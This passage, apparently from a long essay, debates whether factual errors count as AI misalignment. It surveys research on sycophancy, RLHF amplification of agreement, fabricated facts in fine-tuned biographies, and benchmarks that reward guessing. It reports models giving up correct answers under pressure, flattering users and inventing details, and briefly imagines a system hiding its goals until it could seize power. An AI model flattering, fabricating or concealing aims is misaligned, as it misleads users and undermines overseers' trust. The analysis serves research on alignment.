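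Mathematics is at the other extreme. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides whether the model has succeeded, the proxy is the same as the objective. A model that can't find the proof lacks the capability to do the task but has no alignment problem.

This suggests that a factual error is misalignment if training favoured it. The misprint counts, because pre-training rewarded the model for predicting text that included the wrong figure. The guess also counts if the developers' tests rewarded guessing, as does giving in if raters preferred agreement. But if the developers had checked thousands of dose calculations against correct answers and the model still slipped in a long division, the error would show only a lack of ability, because nothing in training would have favoured it. Under intent alignment, by contrast, neither the misprint nor the slip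 counts as misalignment.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give the idea a mathematical form. They represent a task as a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own kind of example, its own measure of error (or "loss") and a highest acceptable loss. For a system *h*, the quantity to minimise is

P(*L*(*h*, *r*) > τ(*r*)),

where *r* is a requirement drawn at random from the collection, *L*(*h*, *r*) is the system's average loss on that requirement and τ(*r*) is the acceptable limit. In words, it is the probability that the system violates a randomly chosen requirement.

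Setting a separate limit for each kind of error stops a system from making up for a dangerous failure with small gains elsewhere. Suppose that of 1,000 questions from patients, 980 concern common painkillers and 20 concern a medicine that is deadly in excess. Model A answers 975 of the painkiller questions correctly and none of the questions about the deadly medicine, while model B answers 950 and all 20. Model A has the higher overall accuracy, 97.5% to 97%. But if the limits are at most 5% wrong answers about painkillers and at most 1% about the deadly medicine, both models meet the first limit and only B meets the second. If one of these two requirements is picked at random, with equal chances, the probability that the model violates it (its violation probability) is one half for A and zero for B. A developer who wanted to include factual accuracy in alignment could use such limits to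 specify which errors matter most, which a single accuracy score can't do.

However, the formula no longer separates misalignment from inability, because it counts every violation, including those of a model too weak to meet the requirement. A second measure, which comes closer to the original definition, takes the average size of the violations over the whole collection of requirements and subtracts the average over those used in training. A large positive result means that success in training overstated how well the model meets the requirements as a whole. A model that failed equally badly everywhere would score zero, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a small gap does not by itself guarantee good performance.

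### The verdicts side by side

In this table, "yes" means that the answer counts as a failure of alignment.

| Definition | Misprint | Gives in | Guess | Developer's order | Novelist's uncle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | No | Usually | If it knows it is guessing | Toward the patient only | No |
| Good outcomes | If harm follows | If harm follows | If harm follows | If harm follows | No |
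| Task Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Helpful, honest, harmless: main text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helpful, honest, harmless: appendix | No | Yes | If it knows it is guessing | Toward the patient only | No |
| Person's intentions (Gabriel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Toward the patient only | No |
| Gap between objective and proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whose objective | No |

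The definitions differ most on the misprint. It is the only variant in which nothing is wrong except the model's false belief, so anyone who counts it as misalignment holds a broad definition. The uncle's line isn't misalignment under any of the definitions, so a false sentence isn't always a failure even under the broadest one.

### The argument from intention

The table shows how people use the word, but not who is right. One argument for a broad definition starts from the idea that accuracy matters to alignment because people want it:

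1. People who ask factual questions want true answers.
2. An aligned system gives people what they want.
3. So a false answer to a factual question is a failure of alignment.

The first premise would be false if it covered everything that people ask an assistant to write. The novelist wants the uncle to be wrong, and a student preparing for a debate may want the best case for a position that the evidence doesn't support. Neither is sincerely asking a factual question, so restricting the premise to people who are would exclude both cases. Some exceptions remain. A frightened patient who asks whether an operation is safe may mainly want comfort, and a hiker who asks how far it is to the village will be content with "five kilometres" when the distance is 5.3.

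A more careful version is that people who sincerely ask a factual question ordinarily want an answer that is true enough for their purpose. This seems right and certainly covers the patient who asks about a maximum dose. It also covers the insistent patient if "want" means what the patient would prefer on reflection. But Großmann's warning about hindsight applies. If nobody specifies beforehand what the person wanted, almost any disappointing answer can be called "unintended" afterwards, and the premise becomes true by definition.

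The second premise has a more serious problem, which is that it makes every limit on a system's ability a failure of alignment. Someone who uses a chess program to play a match wants to win. If an aligned system gives people what they want, a program that loses is misaligned, and a faster processor would make it more aligned. A translation program that can't translate a rare word would also be misaligned, as would a robot that can't lift a heavy box.

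A supporter of Task Reliability can accept the result. Jha and colleagues write that improving alignment on that conception just means improving a system's capacity to carry out tasks. This position is consistent, but it makes "alignment" mean little more than "capability". Anyone who wanted to ask whether a losing chess program was trying to win would need a different word.

The premise is also wrong in the opposite direction, because some people want things that an aligned system shouldn't provide. Gabriel notes that a system may need limits on how readily it follows human wishes, because people could use it to harm others or themselves. Refusing to help a burglar with a lock doesn't make an assistant misaligned in any sense that most people would care about.

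An obvious repair is to define an aligned system as one that *tries* to give people what they legitimately want. The chess program passes, since it is trying to win. But then it follows only that an aligned system tries to answer sincere factual questions truthfully, so a false answer shows misalignment only if the system was not really trying. The assistant that gave in to pressure fails, and the one with the misprint passes, unless trying includes some effort to check. If that assistant could have looked up the manufacturer's leaflet in a second and didn't, it may not have been trying very hard.

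#### Asserting a falsehood and failing at a task

A defender of the broad definition can reply that the chess comparison leaves out what the assistant tells the user. A chess program plays its best move without claiming that the move will win, and when it loses, the user can see the lost position on the board. The assistant that says "twelve" presents the figure as the answer and invites the patient to rely on it. The patient, who asked because of not knowing, can't see the error. A closer comparison would be a chess program that displayed "this move wins" as it blundered away its queen. The assistant could also have avoided misleading anyone by saying that it didn't know.

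This reply is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its defender wants. It explains what is wrong with the guess, where the model asserts more than it has grounds for. But the assistant that believes the misprint could not sincerely have answered "I don't know", because as far as it could tell, it did know. The reply is an objection to unwarranted confidence, which a system can avoid while still making false statements.

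Many chess programs make something like assertions when they display an estimate of who is winning. A weak program's estimates are often wrong, but hardly anyone would call the program misaligned. One explanation is that players know the number is an estimate and roughly how far to trust it. If so, the harm in a false statement comes from people relying on it more or less than they should, which is again a question of calibration.

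The argument from intention therefore establishes that an aligned system must make a serious attempt to give a true answer when someone sincerely asks for one, and must be open about its uncertainty. The argument would establish that alignment also requires factual accuracy only if an aligned system had to succeed in giving people what they want, and the chess example counts against that.

### Alignment and truthfulness as independent properties

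Evans and colleagues argue that alignment and truthfulness are distinct by describing systems that have one without the other. A system could be aligned with its principal, meaning the person on whose behalf it acts, but untruthful because the principal wants to deceive other people. Another system might aim to maximise its principal's bank balance while never stating a falsehood. If it stole from other people's accounts, which the principal would disapprove of, and admitted it when asked, it would be misaligned but still truthful.

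The second example applies to any definition in this section that covers more than speech. Truthfulness limits only what a system says, and a truthful system can still do harmful things, so truthfulness isn't enough for alignment.

The first example depends more on definitions, because it assumes that alignment is a relation to a single principal. Someone who thinks a system should be aligned with everyone it talks to, or with society, would say that the deceiver's assistant is misaligned. Someone who already counts false statements against alignment would deny that the system is fully aligned, whoever gave the orders. The example therefore shows what follows from intent alignment but gives an opponent no independent reason to adopt it. It also involves deliberate deception. For the present question, the misprint is a better example of an aligned but untruthful system, because the model's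 goal matches the patient's and only the facts are wrong.

Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness and alignment as separate, but they expect progress on either to help with the other, though they warn that these ideas are especially speculative. A general method for aligning a system with any principal could produce a truthful system if developers chose a principal who valued truthfulness. Strictly, such a system would *intend* to be truthful but might still lack the ability to be so reliably.

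People could also use a truthful system to learn how to build or direct an aligned one. They might ask it which action they would most prefer if they could see the result and think about it for a long time, or whether it would ever knowingly do something they would disapprove of. A system that was hiding its real goals until it could seize power would have to lie, stay silent or give itself away. However, a truthful system may not understand itself well enough to answer, and people could train it to answer such questions truthfully only if they could check what it said about its own workings.

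Evans and colleagues nevertheless consider truthfulness a poor fit as a component of alignment. They argue that it is too weak a guarantee, since a system can satisfy it by staying silent, and also too strong, since it could rule out a very useful answer that was wrong about an unimportant detail. They suggest that for alignment it may be better to consider a system that does its best to give truthful and informative answers, or one that shares everything it knows about a situation. Both suggestions resemble the repaired version of the argument from intention, which replaces the requirement to succeed with a requirement to try.

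### Whether honesty is enough

In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) say that alignment requires more than honesty, even though their definition of honesty is more demanding than that of Evans and colleagues. On their account, an act is honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent as a partner in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means being cooperative in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense. Under his maxims, speakers should be informative, relevant and clear, and should not say anything they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.

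They add their own maxim, Consideration. A speaker should not state something if she has reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake for him, would not rely on it if he knew her evidence. In their example, a careful person named Norma has read a weather report and believes it won't rain. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in rain. Norma's belief is justified, and she could sensibly leave her own umbrella at home. But she knows she is sometimes wrong, and a mistake could be fatal for Bob, so she shouldn't tell him flatly that it won't rain.

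Consideration makes honesty more demanding in the dosage case. The guess is dishonest because the assistant lacks adequate evidence for it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count negligent falsehoods as dishonest, and they think the worry that honest systems might state them arose only because Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty required too little. Even the assistant with the misprint may fall short of honesty. If it has reason to know that language models sometimes absorb errors and that an overdose is dangerous, it should mention the leaflet or a pharmacist along with its figure. It can then still be wrong without being dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept that someone can honestly state a falsehood by mistake, so their definition of honesty rules out carelessness but does not require accuracy.

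They also address strategic delusion, in which a system comes to believe a falsehood so that it can state it honestly. They compare this to a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. He is sincere when he says so at the meeting, but the statement is part of a longer deception that began when he chose to take the pill. A system that was honest in all its acts would not start such a plan. This answers the worry about a system that deludes itself, but it helps less when a seller trains the false belief into a model that had no part in the plan, because the deception is then the seller's.

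They argue that an honest system is not necessarily aligned, because a good agent sometimes has to be dishonest. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, lying may be required. Kindness can also occasionally outweigh honesty. A system that could never deceive anyone would get these cases wrong.

They direct this against the philosopher N. G. Laskowski, who argues in *Honest AI* (2025) that honest AI systems are aligned. According to *Book Chapter*, a short notice from MINT, a research group with which Laskowski is affiliated, the theory centres on vindicating human expectations. Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard set out the underlying idea of honesty elsewhere. The University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) describes acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow." Laskowski concludes that a system is aligned with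 people if it vindicates their trust by always acting as they are entitled to expect under the relevant norms.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reject the conclusion because they reject this idea of honesty. They describe a man who notices that a draft contract promises him 17% of his new partner's profits, although the two had agreed on 16%, and who points out the mistake. She was not entitled to expect this of a mere business partner, yet he is clearly being honest, and his act gives her new reasons to trust him. So honesty can go beyond what people are entitled to expect.

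This dispute is partly about words. Howard and Laskowski call an act dishonest only if it culpably breaks a norm and thereby violates trust the other person is entitled to. Someone who lies to a murderer to save a life is not culpable, so by their definition the lie isn't dishonest, and a system could tell it while remaining both honest and aligned. The contract case shows that honesty sometimes exceeds what people may expect, but honest systems could still always meet at least that standard. Laskowski's claim that honesty and alignment are the same is therefore harder to refute than the murderer case suggests, but that is because his notion of honesty already includes so much of morality.

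His view of a false answer about a medicine would depend on what patients may expect of the assistant. If pharmacists' norms apply to it, patients may expect it to check its figures, and a misprint that it could easily have caught would breach their trust. If it is more like a friend with some medical knowledge, they may expect less. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that AI systems do not yet have a settled role of this kind. People use the same assistant as a friend, a doctor and a research aid, sometimes within one conversation, and each role has different standards of honesty.

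Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also doubt that honesty applies to every system. People rely on an alarm clock, but they don't trust it in a way that would make them feel betrayed if it failed to ring. Only something that it makes sense to treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that predicts without goals of its own, and they base their case for its safety partly on honesty. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that the right standard for such a system is reliability, as it is for a calculator.

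## Whether training on human approval makes accuracy a separate goal

The strongest practical argument for including accuracy in the definition of alignment is based on how developers train models on people's ratings. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so when a falsehood sounds better than the truth, the model learns to state the falsehood. More ratings wouldn't help, because raters would still approve of the same falsehoods. According to this argument, developers therefore have to make accuracy a separate goal and check the model's statements against the facts.

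Like the argument from intention, this one assumes that people want true answers. Its further premise is that training on human approval fails to pass that preference on to the model.

### Accuracy as a constraint

Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan make this case in *Position*, the 2026 paper with the vaccination example (Jha and colleagues' paper has the same short title). They propose that an AI system should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call all four "objective alignment goals", so in their usage a false statement about the world can be an alignment failure in itself.

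A constraint is a rule a system may not break, however much it would gain. Kazeev and Phan explain why this matters with a medical example. Patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system optimised only for health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. If honesty were just one term in an overall score, a large enough health benefit would outweigh a lie. With honesty as a constraint, the system may choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, but may not make anything up. When no useful reply satisfies every constraint, it declines to answer.

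Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy with calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of ratings. They rely on proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real confidence. A familiar example is the Brier score, which charges a penalty of

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that is 70% sure of rain expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. Sounding more certain than it is costs it points, and nobody's approval can change that. The Brier score also penalises ignorance, which a calibration test alone does not: a model that says 50% about everything pays 0.25 every time.

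An accuracy score only becomes a constraint once somebody sets a pass mark. If the constraint allowed no false statements, only a system that said nothing could be sure of meeting it. If it allowed some, the developer would have to decide in advance how much error to accept in return for useful answers, and a constraint was supposed to rule out that kind of trade.

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that, if users like flattery, an accurate assistant will lose customers to a flattering one. They reply that the companies themselves treat sycophancy as a defect. For example, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic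 replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. The withdrawal shows that a company will act in an extreme case, but it is weak evidence that the company would give up milder flattery that its customers enjoy.

Another objection is that combining many people's preferences is democratically legitimate in a way that a fixed standard is not. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair procedure can still produce a false result, and that raters are not much like an electorate, since in practice a model learns the preferences of whichever people the developer's budget covered. They also consider the objection that their standards are a product of Western culture. They grant that any defence of a standard comes from some tradition, but point out that accuracy can be checked against the world. Whether twelve tablets damage the liver doesn't depend on what a population prefers to believe,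 while no comparable check can settle a dispute about gender roles. They accept, though, that no answer can satisfy the constraint where a law compels a false statement.

The objection most relevant to the definition of alignment comes from Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, that an AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such idealised people would presumably reject flattering falsehoods, so the definition would not need to mention accuracy separately. Kazeev and Phan reply that the idealisation already assumes accuracy, because it is defined by what people would want if they knew more. Developers can also test accuracy today, but nobody knows how to compute what an idealised humanity would want.

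### What raters reward

The argument depends on raters preferring agreeable falsehoods to unwelcome truths. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that, in preference data released by Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. But users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases by using a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid. The model also rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a sample of 299 replies, it matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers then compared the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected in three public datasets. The table gives the percentage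 of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. On factual matters, the preference is strongest when the user is right. Raters in Chatbot Arena, an open website where people vote between two replies, strongly preferred replies that validated mistaken moral and interpersonal claims. But in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred replies that resisted such claims. Whether raters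 reward agreeable falsehoods therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

Even good ratings can train a model to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly favour replies that agree, and the model may learn to agree in general. It could then agree with the patient who insists on twelve tablets, even though no rater approved of such a reply.

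Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the trained model gives a reply *y* with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)).

Here π₀(*y*) is the reply's probability before this training, *r*(*y*) is its score from the reward model, and β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring replies. Sycophancy grows when replies that agree with a false claim tend to score higher than replies that correct it.

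Suppose that a model has only two possible replies to a patient's false claim, one that agrees and one that corrects it, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. A reward model that reproduces those ratings scores the agreeing reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that started out agreeing 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 56% at β = 4. A model so certain of the right dose that it never agreed would not change, because this training can only amplify replies that the model already gives. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up tested.

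The habit may not begin with ratings, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models that had only been pre-trained to finished assistants. After a model had correctly answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Wherever the comparison was possible, the fine-tuned versions gave up correct answers more often than the base model they came from. When the reply named a wrong alternative, they switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

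The models already gave in like this after training on example replies, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family but worsened it in the OLMo 2 family. Base models also had a different weakness. They were more likely to choose a wrong answer if someone in the prompt suggested it before the question, and a professor's suggestion had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Yao and colleagues studied models that answered with a single letter and did no reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to today's leading assistants. But the results are evidence against blaming all sycophancy on training for approval, since some of it comes from ordinary text and some from example replies.

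Some inappropriate agreement with users doesn't come from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, such agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Unfamiliar facts and long answers

Example replies can also teach a model to make things up, even if every statement in them is true. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *FLAME* with Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. Their main measure was the share of factual claims in a text that a reference source supports.

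Researchers had the smallest Llama 2 model write biographies with and without relevant documents to consult. With documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without. Yet after training on the document-based biographies, the model scored only 35.7% when it wrote without documents, lower than the 37.9% it reached after training on its own unaided attempts. The gap was larger with preference training. A model trained to favor the document-based biographies over its own fell to 23.5%, while one trained to favor the more accurate of its unaided attempts rose to 41.6%.

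The likely explanation is that the document-based biographies were full of facts the model did not know. A few examples are more likely to teach it to include many precise dates and places in a biography, whether or not it knows them, than to teach it the facts themselves.

Lin and colleagues then trained a larger Llama 2 model as a general assistant and tested it on biographies at each stage:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct share of facts | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
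|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After human-written examples | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After preference training as well | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| With FLAME at both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

In the preference stage, the model itself scored replies for how well they followed instructions, so the scores weren't strictly human approval. They favoured longer, more detailed replies, and the biographies became about a fifth longer. The biographies contained more correct facts, but the number of wrong ones grew faster.

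FLAME changes both training stages. For requests that call for facts, it takes the example replies from the base model, so they contain less information that is new to the model. In the preference stage, it adds a second reward based on the share of facts that retrieved documents support. The resulting model recovered about half of the lost accuracy and followed instructions as well as before. This supports treating accuracy as a separate target, since the reward for following instructions had not produced it.

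Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation about unfamiliar facts more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. A stronger model split 3,468 human-written replies into separate claims. For each claim that required knowledge, it wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrote the replies without the unknown claims, or turned a reply into a refusal if too little was left. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on the rewritten replies.

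A model trained on the original replies refused four of 500 requests for biographies, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. A second model, trained on the rewritten replies, refused 252 of the requests, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims. By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the second model's refusals concerned people about whom the first had made things up. Oddly, the second model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of those asked for creative writing, which didn't need to be factual.

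To check the cause, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and changed only the proportion of known claims. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the model's statements in biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half the claims were unknown and 39.1% when all were unknown. Training on half unknown claims therefore reduced support almost as much as training on only unknown claims, at least in this one small model.

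The models in this study became more truthful because they stopped answering questions they would have got wrong. They did not become more accurate in the sense of answering more questions correctly. The best method compared the human-written replies with what the model could recall, and consulted no outside source. Becker and colleagues also tried removing whatever Wikipedia didn't support from the base model's own replies, but this raised the supported share only to 42.3%. Training on the base model's replies without checking them, as in the first stage of FLAME, brought no gain.

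### How tests reward guessing

Standard tests of knowledge score answers against a key, so they don't depend on anyone's approval. The keys are mostly right, but training a model to do well on these tests can still teach it to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and scoring the answer to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

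*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and the expected score is *p*, as on an ordinary test. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would make the break-even confidence two-thirds.) The assistant that gives equal weight to three doses would lose 1.67 points on average by guessing, while one that was 90% sure would gain 0.6 on average.

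The choice of threshold can change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues' plain-language account of their work reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For every 100 questions, the older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined one. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. At *t* = 0, o4-mini scores 24 and the newer model 22. At *t* = 0.75, o4-mini would score −201 and the newer model −56. Both models might have answered differently if the questions had mentioned such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold for a similar reason, because a model can't choose sensibly between guessing and declining without information about the penalty for a mistake.

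This result complicates the argument from approval, because simply adding accuracy as a goal and checking it against the world would reward o4-mini's guesses. Penalizing confident errors does reduce false statements, so Kazeev and Phan's calibration and forecasting scores are a better choice than a plain count of correct answers. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 raised the question of how many extra right answers make up for an extra wrong one. The threshold sets that number, which is one at *t* = 0.5 and three at *t* = 0.75.

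### A single model of sycophancy and hallucination

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) claims that sycophancy and hallucination have the same mathematical form. It considers a system that repeatedly chooses between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it. Raters approve of agreement with probability *p*ₛ and of correction with probability *p*ₕ. The system doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn from the approval it gets.

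It also starts with a false assumption, that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, then honesty wins approval with probability 1 − θ. It can't conceive of raters who usually approve of both. If it agrees a share *s* of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = *s* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*ₕ).

It then agrees if θ is above one half and corrects the user if θ is below.

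Suppose that raters approve of honest corrections 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. A system that always agrees will settle on θ = 0.6 and keep agreeing, because it estimates that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time. A system that always corrects the user will settle on θ = 0.2 and stay honest. Both habits are stable, although honesty earns more approval. If the system modeled the raters correctly, it would choose honesty whenever *p*ₕ was higher than *p*ₛ. Under the false assumption, it is sure to end up honest only if raters approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

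Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and the honest correction with a true but less fluent reply. Fixing hallucination therefore requires raters to approve of the truth more often than not and disapprove of the falsehood more often than not. On this account, a developer can't fix sycophancy or hallucination just by making truth somewhat more rewarding than falsehood.

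The shared form follows from the substitution, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a conceptual generalisation, not a new theorem. It shows that the two failures would behave alike if they had the same structure, but whether they have it depends on the assumptions. The model assumes that the system has only two possible replies, optimises only for approval, learns from approval as an ideal statistician would, and puts truth and its proxy at opposite ends of one scale. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of AI models match their predictions, but behaviour is only indirect evidence of what a model can represent. At least some AI models can distinguish the truth from what someone wants to hear, as Mythos 5.1 did when it wrote falsehoods on request.

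The model also assumes that the true reply is always available. That may hold for sycophancy, where the assistant has often just given the correct answer, but not for much of what people call hallucination, where the assistant has no correct answer to give.

### Errors that a better proxy would not remove

Someone who prefers a narrow definition can accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that it calls for a broader one. The developers wanted true answers, trained the model on a proxy for them, and got what the proxy rewarded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define alignment as the gap between goal and proxy, so their definition already counts this as misalignment. Shapira and colleagues take a similar view of tasks with an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, saying that the developer has specified the reward badly if it favours wrong answers.

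The practical remedies don't require a new definition of alignment. A developer can reward supported facts, as Lin and colleagues did, or penalise wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues propose, to bring the training signal closer to what people wanted all along. Developers then need to measure accuracy separately, but they don't have to make it a separate goal.

Kazeev and Phan might answer that developers neglect whatever they don't list as a goal. This worry is reasonable, but a company can list accuracy as a goal without calling it part of alignment, as OpenAI does in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

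The reply is weaker if alignment means intent alignment. Under that definition, the assistant that gives in to the patient is misaligned. But a model that has learned from unfamiliar examples to fill its biographies with dates may be unable to tell which dates it invented. It may be trying to write a true biography and failing. Its error comes from a bad proxy but doesn't count as misalignment under this definition.

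Some errors have causes other than a bad proxy. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. A model could make these errors even if no rater preferred them. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right. Other questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are too hard for any computer. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors like these, which they call "competency failures", from their analysis of sycophancy because such errors occur even when the user has expressed no opinion.

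Ignorance doesn't force a model to say anything false, because it can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer, which is harder. Once training no longer rewards guesses or flattery, the remaining errors are mostly those a model makes when it doesn't know something and has no sign that it doesn't.

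Suppose regulators lowered the maximum dose of a medicine from ten tablets to eight last week, and an assistant without web access tells a patient the maximum is ten. Every source it learned from gave that figure, and raters who checked the answer against the leaflet at the time were right to approve it. The assistant would give the same answer to any question about the dose, so the claim would pass the recall test that Becker and colleagues used, and the assistant's confidence would exceed a threshold of 0.75. Faults in human approval did not cause this error, so calling the answer misaligned requires some other reason.

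## Whether motives should be kept apart from knowledge

The assistant that tells a patient last week's maximum dose is trying to help but doesn't know the limit has changed. Christiano would still call such a system aligned. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. In his view, that person is no less aligned for misunderstanding an instruction, failing to foresee a side effect, or not realising that the employer would mind it. The same is true if the person tries to build an aligned AI system and builds a misaligned one.

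Knowing when to ask is partly a skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buying fruit has to guess whether the employer prefers apples or oranges. In deciding whether to ask, a well-meaning assistant considers how much the choice matters, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it can get any of these wrong. An aligned system may therefore fail to mention its uncertainty because it misjudged whether the user would want to know.

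Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, describes this as dividing the problem into motivation (building a system that tries to do what we want) and competence (making it able to). He contrasts this with an older approach, which first defines the desired behavior exactly and then builds a system that optimises for it. With that approach, a slight error in the definition can lead a powerful optimiser to a very bad result. Shah expects slightly imperfect motivation to do less damage, though he admits that this depends on what "slightly" means. He also notes that people do sincerely try to help each other, whereas nobody can write down everything another person values and work out the best way to achieve it. The drawback is that "trying" is much vaguer than an exact definition.

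### The argument for a narrow definition

The case for restricting "alignment" to motives can be put as follows:

1. A system may state a falsehood because it doesn't know the truth or because it is trying to do something other than inform.
2. These failures need different remedies.
3. Developers will mostly fix ignorance anyway as they make systems more capable, but greater capability does not fix bad motives.
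4. In a very capable system, bad motives are more dangerous than ignorance.
5. So researchers need a term for the problem of motives alone, and "alignment" should be that term.

The first premise is true of the system's state when it answers, and MASK shows that researchers can measure the difference at least roughly. It is less true of how the failures arise, because the same training can teach a model both to flatter people and to invent dates.

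To illustrate the second premise, suppose a developer gives the manufacturer's leaflet to two assistants that have been giving patients the wrong dose. One had learned a misprint, and the leaflet corrects it. The other already knew the right dose but gives in to insistent patients, so the leaflet changes nothing. Some remedies, however, work on both kinds of failure. A penalty for confident errors discourages a model from guessing and from agreeing with claims it knows are false.

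Shah supports the fourth premise by arguing that a system that tries to do what we want will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Unlike a system with opposed aims, it has no reason to resist when people point out a mistake. He accepts that a well-meaning system could still cause a catastrophe, for example by building a badly motivated successor.

The conclusion contains two claims, one about the need for a term and one about which word to use. Christiano was firm only about the need. He had no strong view on whether the word should be "alignment", and later settled on "intent alignment". But he gave reasons for using "alignment" in the narrow sense. He thought most people who used the word were already talking about what a system aims at, and "beneficial AI" was available as a name for everything that makes AI turn out well. He also asked whether a broad definition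 would include improving a system's predictions about the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. If so, he thought the definition would be useless because it would no longer distinguish alignment from capability.

### Direction of fit

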